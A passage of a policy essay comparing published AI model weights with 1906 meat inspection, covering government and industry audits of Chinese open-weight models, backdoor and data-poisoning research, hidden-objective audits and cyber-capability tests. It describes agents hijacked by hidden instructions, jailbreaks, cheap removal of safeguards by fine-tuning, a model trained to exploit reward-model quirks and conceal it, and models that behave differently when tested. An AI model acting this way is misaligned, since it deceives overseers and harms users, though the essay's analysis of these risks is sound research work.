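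Opponents of AI regulation tend to make an argument like Kolko's without mentioning meat inspection. Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* likens Anthropic's requests for regulation to the partnerships between government and business that it considers typical of the period Kolko studied. Gold also warns of regulatory capture but gives no historical example. Supporters of open weights more often compare models to open-source software, as Meta has done, according to Lawfare.

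### Having the product without seeing the plant

In 1906, anyone could buy a can of potted ham and ask a chemist to analyse the contents, but the can came with no record of the dirty floor or the stale scraps. Sinclair and the investigators found out about those by going into the plants.

Outsiders who have a model's published weights are in roughly the position of the person with the can, because they have the finished product but seldom the training data. The Open Source Initiative says that regulators with open weights "see only the end result, not the steps taken to reach it". Customers of a closed model have even less, since they can use the model but can't examine its weights.

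| | Meat Inspection Act | Pure Food and Drug Act | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the product | Government inspectors | Government chemists | Anyone with the skill and equipment |
| What they can examine | Animals, meat and the whole plant | Samples of the product | The finished model |
| When | Before sale | Usually after the product leaves the factory | After release |
| Power over a bad product | Condemn it and watch its destruction | Ask a court to seize it | Warn people or offer a modified version |
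| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The examiners and their funders |

The comparison is unfair to open weights in one respect. Inspectors have to examine every carcass because each is different, whereas copies of a model's weights are identical, so a fault one researcher finds is present in all of them and a single thorough examination can serve every user. This advantage disappears once somebody fine-tunes the model, because the modified version may behave differently.

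The comparison between open weights and meat inspection is weakest when an examiner finds something dangerous. A meat inspector can stop a carcass from leaving the plant, but a researcher can only warn the people who have already downloaded the weights. The closest equivalent to meat inspection is testing before release, when the developer still has the only copies. The 1906 Act is therefore a better precedent for pre-release testing than for relying on people to examine the weights afterwards.

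The labels of 1891 suggest another risk. A company choosing an open-weight model may assume experts have already checked it, when the developer has only made checking possible. The more people assume this, the less reason each has to pay for an examination.

### Harm to buyers and harm to bystanders

Better information helps remedy bad meat because it reduces the information asymmetry between packers and consumers, and the consumers who receive it are also the people at risk. Someone who reads about potted ham can stop eating it, and packers who lose customers have a reason to clean up.

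Misuse of an AI model usually causes external harm, which information does much less to prevent. A hospital may read an accurate account of a model, but criminals may use the same account to choose that model for breaking into the hospital's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that open weights make a model the user's property, free from corporate restrictions. This also leaves no gatekeeper to stop a criminal from using the model for hacking or terrorism.

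Food law has long dealt with external harm too. The 1907 appropriations act also gave the Bureau of Animal Industry money to quarantine livestock and to buy and destroy diseased or exposed animals, so that illnesses such as pleuro-pneumonia would not spread between states. A label on a sick cow might protect its buyer, but not the neighbor whose herd catches the disease. Congress used inspection and labels to protect people who ate meat, and quarantine to protect other people's animals. Quarantine is the closer comparison for a model that could help criminals, though an imperfect one, since a disease spreads without anyone intending it to.

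Many harms from AI lie between these cases. If a model writes faulty code, the programmer who chose it suffers and has good reason to read a report about the fault. If a bank uses a biased model to assess loans, the harm falls on applicants, who did not choose the model. A researcher who exposes the bias helps those applicants only if the bank cares about its reputation or a court or regulator makes it act.

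### Restaurant grades and private testing

The best-known evidence that disclosure improves food safety comes from Los Angeles. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display in their windows a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared illness in Los Angeles with illness in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and diners became more responsive to differences in hygiene. The result became a standard example of how information can make companies behave better without new rules about the product.

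The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The drop in illness therefore cannot be credited to the grades, though diners may still have used them to choose cleaner restaurants.

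Even if the original finding had held up, it would only weakly support replacing regulators with public information. A government inspector visited each restaurant, scored it against a common standard and could close it if conditions were dangerous. The card in the window only showed diners the result. People who examine published weights have no common standard, no duty to examine any particular model and no simple grade to give the public.

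Nutrition labels also depend on somebody checking them. Some writers propose them as a template for AI disclosure, and the venture capital firm a16z has proposed something similar in *AI Model Facts*. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that American food labelling is a poor example to copy, because the government leaves much of the work to private companies and people often have no remedy when a label is wrong. It quotes the scholar Heinzerling, who writes that the food system "fails to deliver the transparency it seems to promise".

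Regulators can also limit the information buyers get. After officials found mad cow disease in the United States in December 2003, Japan stopped importing American beef. Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meatpacker, wanted to win back Japanese customers by testing every animal it slaughtered. The Department of Agriculture controlled the sale of the test kits and refused to let the company buy them. It argued that the tests could not reliably detect the disease in young cattle, so a clean result might give false assurance. In *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef v. Department of Agriculture* (2008), a divided federal appeals court held that the department had the authority to restrict the tests.

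The department had reason to worry about false assurance, as the canned-meat labels of 1891 had shown. But it could have let Creekstone test and required the company to explain what a negative result meant. The case is a good argument for keeping outside inspection legal even where a government runs its own tests. With published weights, a researcher who doubts an official finding can test the model again without permission from the regulator or the developer.

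## What outsiders can find in published weights, and what happens next

People who download a model can test it in secret, retrain it, record its internal calculations and compare it with earlier versions. Since 2025, security researchers and government testers have documented serious faults in open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Many of those faults would also have shown up in tests of the developer's own service, and the people who found them could not repair the copies already in use.

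### Testing in private

The simplest method is to give a model thousands of prompts and count the bad answers. Customers of a closed service can do this too, but the developer can see their prompts, and the model may change halfway through. Researchers with the weights need only the hardware to run the test, and they know that every prompt went to the same model. They can keep their prompts secret, so the developer can't train the next version to pass the test.

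*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, is a detailed example. It examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and used another language model to score the security of the code. A person also scored a sample of 85 answers, and by that comparison the scoring model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

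When the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1's code also became less secure when the prompt linked the customer to the Uyghurs or to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The evidence for any one phrase is modest. Of the 250 programs produced for the Tibet description, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Testing 121 phrases will also turn up some differences by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the effect was strongest for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same bias, often more strongly.

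Access to the weights helped most in explaining R1's refusals. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after generating a detailed plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran the bare model, without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app, so the refusals had to come from the weights. Someone using the app could not have ruled out a filter. A company that runs R1 on its own servers would avoid DeepSeek's filters but still get any behavior that comes from the weights.

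Governments have run broader audits. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

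Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the audit served a political purpose as well as a technical one. Anyone who doubts the results, including DeepSeek, can rerun the public benchmarks on the published weights, but outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests.

Later audits covered other Chinese developers. CAISI (2025) asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers supported. The answers supported about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an examiner who worked only in English would have missed most of the problem. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did not stop the model from helping to develop tools for exploiting security flaws.

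Most of this work did not require the weights. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek tests on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model whose weights Moonshot had not yet published.

| Model and release date | Examiner | Time until results were ready | Could a customer of the developer's service have found the same thing? |
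|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | CrowdStrike | Ten months | The insecure code, probably; the origin of the refusals, no |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | CAISI | Four months | Yes, for hijacking and jailbreaks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI | Five weeks | Partly, because the service might add its own filters |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Three weeks | Probably |

The delays have shortened, but even three weeks is long enough for a popular model to spread widely.

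### Retraining a model and comparing versions

An ordinary test measures only what a model does when asked. The model may refuse a dangerous request, or do badly because nobody trained it for that kind of task. To find out what it could do, an examiner fine-tunes a copy on examples of the task and tests it again. If the score jumps after a little training, most of the ability was already there. A criminal with the weights could also fine-tune the model, so the second score is a better measure of what publishing the weights makes possible.

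OpenAI used this method on its own gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. It trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copies still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that they did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high capability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because somebody with more money or better examples might get further. Outsiders can now check OpenAI's result by repeating the experiment, but an alarming finding would come too late to stop the release.

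Examiners can also compare two versions of a model by giving both the same prompts, or by subtracting one file of weights from the other to see which parts changed. Subtraction works only when the two models have the same structure. Bengio and colleagues describe research into how to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. Reliable methods would help settle disputes like the one over whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

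Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek's R1 reveals changes in both ability and censorship. On a standard set of real programming problems, the January 2025 version solved 25.4% and the May version 44.6%, according to CAISI. But the May version was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, which makes it more censored than the January one. App users usually get the new abilities and restrictions together and have no old version to compare, but anyone who kept the January file can still run it.

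Companies that adapt a model have their own reason to make such comparisons. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Safety tests by the developer or an outsider may therefore no longer describe the model a company is using.

### Studying what happens inside

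Someone with a model's weights can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. They can do this for thousands of passages and look for patterns that recur with a particular subject, such as flattery or computer passwords. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's answers change. If the answers change, the pattern helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

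*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic that tested whether such methods help uncover something a model conceals. The researchers trained a model to exploit known quirks in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams that knew nothing about this training to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

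This is some of the best evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done with the weights alone, which is all that most open-weight developers provide. Bengio and colleagues also report that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings have so far seen little use in commercial systems.

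### Why weights do not read like source code

Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run. They give each function a name and a job, so a reader can follow the program step by step. A model's weights come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers together until the model's answers improve. Any one number may contribute to answers about both cooking and tax law. If a model has learned to refuse requests from Falun Gong, its file contains no line stating that rule, so nobody can find the rule by searching for it.

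*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, reports that some users compare weights to pre-compiled software, which is source code already translated into machine instructions. The comparison slightly overstates how easy weights are to interpret. Machine instructions are tedious to read, but each has a fixed meaning, and security analysts regularly work out what a compiled program does.

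*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares a model to a cake, because nobody can recover the full recipe by taking it apart. For example, a model may overuse the word "delve", possibly because its training data included a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can only guess at the cause. CrowdStrike had the same difficulty with R1. Its researchers suspect that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese political rules and accidentally taught it to associate certain groups with bad behaviour, but they could not test this without knowing how DeepSeek had trained it.

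An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can often see the cause in the code and fix it there. Someone examining a model's weights has only a symptom and perhaps a pattern of activations. Further training may remove the symptom, but it may also damage something else, so the examiner has to test the whole model again.

### What the weights leave out

Without the training data, outsiders also cannot reliably tell whether the developer used copyrighted books or private messages. They cannot easily tell whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

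Published weights do not come with the developer's internal test results. A developer may have found a dangerous ability, decided the risk was acceptable and published the model without mentioning the ability. Outsiders can run any test they think of, but they may not know which results worried the developer.

The weights also don't show how a product uses the model. A company that builds a chatbot adds its own instructions, filters and connections to other software, all of which affect what customers see. CrowdStrike deliberately left these out, so its figures describe R1 and may not match what people experienced in DeepSeek's app. The reverse problem is more common, where a model passes every outside test but still causes harm because a company gave it bad instructions or access to files it should not have had.

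Finally, some behaviours appear only in circumstances that no tester tries. The number of possible prompts is practically endless, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, outside examiners will overestimate its safety, just as the developer will.

### Backdoors that examiners may miss

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that gets any application approved after a slight change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and sells the trick to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications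 and finds nothing wrong, because honest applications almost never contain the signal.

In the mathematical definition, honest training produces a classifier *h*, a program that sorts each input into one of two categories, written 1 and −1. The dishonest procedure produces a backdoored classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Given any input *x*, the key holder can compute a very similar input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*), so that a refusal becomes an approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* in a practical amount of time.

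Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings. In the first, the attacker adds a component to an existing model. The component changes the model's answer when the input carries a valid digital signature, the kind of code that protects online payments. An examiner who can only submit inputs will never find one that exposes the backdoor unless they can forge signatures. The proof does not cover examiners who can look inside the model, so published weights might help.

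The second proof covers an examiner who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The attacker follows the standard training method on the agreed data but secretly chooses random numbers that contain a pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can alter an input to reverse the model's answer. To everyone else, the numbers look properly random, but only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of model, these problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the other, finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

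Both types, a method called random Fourier features and a neural network with a single hidden layer, are far simpler than a language model. So the proof does not establish that anyone can hide a perfectly undetectable backdoor in Kimi K3, and it is no evidence that anyone has tried. It does rule out the general claim that full access to a model always lets a competent examiner find what its maker has hidden.

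To guard against a backdoor, an independent party could supply the random numbers or verify each step of training, but it would have to be involved before the model was finished, much as the meat inspectors of 1906 had to be inside the plant. Retraining the finished model may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes.

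Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a more practical problem in language models. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on poisoned data, meaning examples an attacker has designed to teach an unwanted behaviour. The poisoned data had little effect by itself, but when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the model acquired a backdoor.

In a harmless demonstration, the poisoned data consisted of lists of numbers that contained no German, and the signal was a first name in the prompt. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added a large number of clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. In another experiment, the share of harmful answers when the signal was present rose from about 7% to 16%.

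Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the signal and the task always appear together, so a model trained on that data alone doesn't learn to link the behaviour to the signal in particular. It learns the link from the contrast with clean examples, which contain the task without the signal. Someone who examined the poisoned data on its own, or even trained a model on it as a test, could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. This means that publishing the training data as well as the weights would help examiners less than it might seem.

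These experiments used models with about four and eight billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and covered only the fine-tuning stage of training. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Unlike the backdoors in the mathematical proofs, this one is visible to anyone who happens to include the signal in a prompt. Examiners who have the weights can make unlimited guesses at the signal, but they have no list of signals to try.

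### How much open developers disclose

Developers could fill many of the gaps by publishing more about their work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about how each had built its main model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people used it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

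The average was 41 out of 100. The five companies whose main model had open weights averaged about 50, and the eight with closed models about 35. Among the open companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 81. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models were much more influential, averaged 30, below the average for closed developers. Writer, another supplier to businesses, scored 72 without publishing the weights of its main model.

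Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but does not ensure it. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring. Companies get credit for publishing their weights, and further credit for disclosing the model's size and structure, which are hard to hide once the weights are out.

The gap does not extend to everything outside examiners need. On questions about risk, Alibaba scored zero, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 20%, and Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model's abilities.

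The index measures what companies disclose, which can be incomplete or wrong, and it covers models that were current in May 2025. Still, three of the best-known open developers published their weights and disclosed little else, which gives legislators good reason not to treat publishing weights as a substitute for a disclosure rule.

### Heartbleed, xz and the claim about many eyes

Two famous cases in open-source software have tested the idea that bugs get found when many people can read the code. In April 2014, security researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the public code of OpenSSL for more than two years. OpenSSL, a free program, encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could send a server a short message that overstated its own length, and the server would reply with whatever came next in its memory, sometimes including passwords.

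Openness helped once somebody examined the code. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found the flaw independently, and OpenSSL's developers released a fix on the day the flaw became public. But few people had been checking the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although many of the world's richest companies relied on it. Technology companies began funding the project properly only after the flaw was disclosed.

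The xz case, ten years later, was sabotage. An unknown person using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. After becoming one of the people in charge of xz, Jia Tan added a backdoor in February 2024 that could have let its owner break into computers around the world. Jia Tan disguised part of the backdoor as test data and put another part only in the packaged release, so people who read the main public copy of the code would not have seen the whole attack.

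Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the following month because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions before they reached most users. Supporters of openness can fairly point out that Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate. He was also lucky, since a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed.

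Like Freund, anyone running a copy of an AI model can notice strange behaviour. But Freund could also trace what he noticed to particular files and show other engineers exactly how the attack worked, which mostly isn't possible with a model. CrowdStrike's researchers had R1's weights and 30,250 answers, but could still only suggest a cause.

Both cases also show that people need skill, time and a reason to examine published weights. Lee and colleagues found that members of the Reddit forum chose open models for reliability, privacy, freedom from censorship and the chance to experiment. They also found members sharing tools for evaluating models, so some checking happens along the way. But a person who wants a private assistant on a home computer is unlikely to spend months looking for a hidden backdoor. Government offices and security companies, which had budgets for the work, did the main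 audits of Chinese models.

### Getting a fault repaired

When someone finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can correct the copy on its own computers, and every customer gets the new version. An open-weight developer can only publish another file. Everyone who downloaded the old one keeps it until they decide to replace it, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees they will. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write their framework.

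Heartbleed shows how slowly even willing users install fixes. Nearly three years after the fix came out, the search engine Shodan still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices online. Replacing a model can take more work than updating OpenSSL, because a company that has fine-tuned the old version must fine-tune the new one and test the result. Some companies chose open weights so that nobody could change a tool they depended on, and they may prefer a known fault to an unfamiliar model. Faults in a popular model also pass into the products that others build from it, and the owners of those products may not know where the faults came from.

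This weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret until a correction is ready, as Drupal's security team does. A method for bypassing an open-weight model's safeguards will keep working on every old copy. Publishing the method warns honest users but also gives criminals instructions they can keep using. Keeping it secret leaves companies unaware that their model is unsafe.

Some companies between the developer and the user can help. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can switch its customers to a corrected version, just as a closed developer can. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish their weights, can remove a dangerous file. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant obstacle for casual users, though determined ones can find another copy.

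Outsiders can also fix faults themselves. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity could not have done this with a closed model, and it is the clearest case of published weights leading directly to a correction. The correction helped only those who switched to Perplexity's version. Some faults are also much harder for outsiders to remove. Nobel and colleagues point out that if a flaw is rooted in a model's structure or training data, users may have to ask the original developer for help, as they would with a closed model.

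The developer may not want to help. DeepSeek had little reason to treat R1's political refusals as a fault, since CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Newspapers reported the model's censorship within days of its release, but the version DeepSeek published four months later was more censored.

Even a developer that would welcome a report may have no system for receiving one. Wan and colleagues asked whether companies had published a procedure for reporting flaws, a reward for reports and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on the group of questions that includes these, and Meta scored 29%. OpenAI, whose main model was closed, scored 71%, and IBM scored 100%.

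IBM's business customers are probably part of the reason. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the risk, so it has a motive to ask hard questions before signing a contract, and it can refuse to sign. People who download a free model have paid nothing and have no contract requiring the developer to fix it.

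## The case that withholding weights limits misuse

The main safety argument for keeping weights closed is that the developer can still step in after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot correct those copies or stop people from misusing them. The argument does not depend on closed models being less dangerous in themselves.

### Controls that end with the download

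The developer of a closed model can intervene at four points. When a request arrives, a separate program can read and block it before the model answers. Anthropic uses programs like this to look for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

The developer can also watch what each account does over time. It can then notice when a user asks how one hospital's login page works, which is an ordinary question, and goes on to ask the same about fifty hospitals. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs" with customers.

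If the developer finds abuse in its usage records, it can close the account. The user may open another under a false name, but that takes time and risks exposure. The developer can also withdraw the model from everyone if it proves more dangerous than expected.

Someone who downloads the weights escapes all four controls. They have no reason to run the filter, their requests never reach the developer, they have no account to close, and the developer cannot delete their copy. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and further training can remove it. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing it from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

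When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights for safety work and gave selected partners access first, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added software to screen risky requests, and set up monitoring of the model's work. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but people who run the weights themselves can leave both out.

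Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had far weaker safeguards than its American rivals. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Part of this difference comes from Z.ai's choices rather than from publishing the weights, since the company could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more. But more refusals would mainly have stopped casual users. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when people run models outside monitored services.

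A developer also cannot take back weights it has published, whereas a closed developer can change its mind after learning how people use its model. An open-weight developer has to decide using what it knows at release, although people often discover what a model can do only later, when somebody trains it further or writes better software around it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the new version passed some hacking tasks on which the old one had scored zero. Z.ai's engineers have skills and computing power that most people lack, but a test of GLM-5.2 as published would still have underestimated what somebody could turn it into.

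The evidence needed before releasing a model's weights should depend on the worst plausible result, because no later decision can limit the damage. Release isn't wrong just because it is irreversible. Readers can't unlearn a scientific paper either, and most papers do no harm.

### Amodei's position and the example of biology

In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He says that whether the government's models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. This position is narrower than the general opposition to open weights that critics often attribute to him.

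His second concern, misuse by criminals and terrorists, is the one where he thinks open weights may add risk. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop an attack, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would instead protect AI companies from competition.

The compulsory tests he proposes instead would cover hacking, biological and alignment risks. He wants the results used to determine whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI.

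Amodei disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Billions of people cannot be immunised quickly, so a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Software is easier to defend because a model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, who can send out a fix within days.

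The evidence on biology is more limited than the evidence on hacking, because no responsible tester will carry out a complete attack. Much of it concerns whether a model will answer dangerous questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which is consistent with SaferAI's result. But someone who gets an answer still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model helps with those. Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on the size of the possible harm. If an irreversible mistake could start a pandemic, even a small probability would justify a good deal of caution.

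His proposed tests would settle only part of his disagreement with the letter. A laboratory can measure whether a model writes a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because that depends on how quickly hospitals install updates and how many criminals learn to use the tools. The same test would also be harder for an open-weight developer to pass, because a closed developer could respond to a bad result by adding filters and monitoring, while an open one would have to show that the model was safe without them.

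### GLM-5.3 and the evidence on hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders rather than the public, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before criminals had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that an open-weight model could also build such exploits by itself.

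Vonk reports the results of two tests of GLM-5.3, run for Anthropic in isolated computer environments. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to build a complete exploit for it. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The other test had 100 tasks based on open-source software, in which a model had to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

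The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance, so "about as good" is a fair description. Both models failed in more than four out of five attempts, but an attacker can have a model keep trying. A score of 4% on 100 tasks is weak evidence by itself that a threshold has been crossed, although Anthropic interprets the rise from zero that way.

One of Anthropic's researchers also ran GLM-5.3 for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. That result is closer to what an attacker would want than a test score is, but it is a single case, chosen by people who wanted to find out whether such an attack was possible.

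In simulated attacks described in the report, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic's researchers chose the attacks, and the company sells Claude. The result shows that GLM-5.3 was easy to misuse, but not that Claude would resist a more determined attacker.

CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, supports Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3's ability, calling it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Open models had also improved quickly. When CAISI ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, released before GLM-5.3, the model did not reach the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models reached it in 20 on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because CAISI counted tasks and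 Anthropic counted attempts, their figures can't be used to measure the exact size of the improvement.

Whether this has led to more harm is a separate question. Early that October, Nathan Lambert, who supports open weights, wrote that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but the level of danger would not have changed suddenly. He presented this as a test of his opponents' predictions.

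A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, which some people called "Black October", followed within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster. He also explained that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit it.

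On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

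This evidence supports part of each side's case. Criminals do use open models, as Anthropic had warned, but so far the result looks more like the acceleration Lambert described than a catastrophe. The agency grouped open models with resold access, so we can't tell how many of the attacks depended on open weights. The October disclosures are even harder to interpret, because defenders also use AI to find and report vulnerabilities, and a rise in reports can mean that software is becoming safer.

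### How much a release adds

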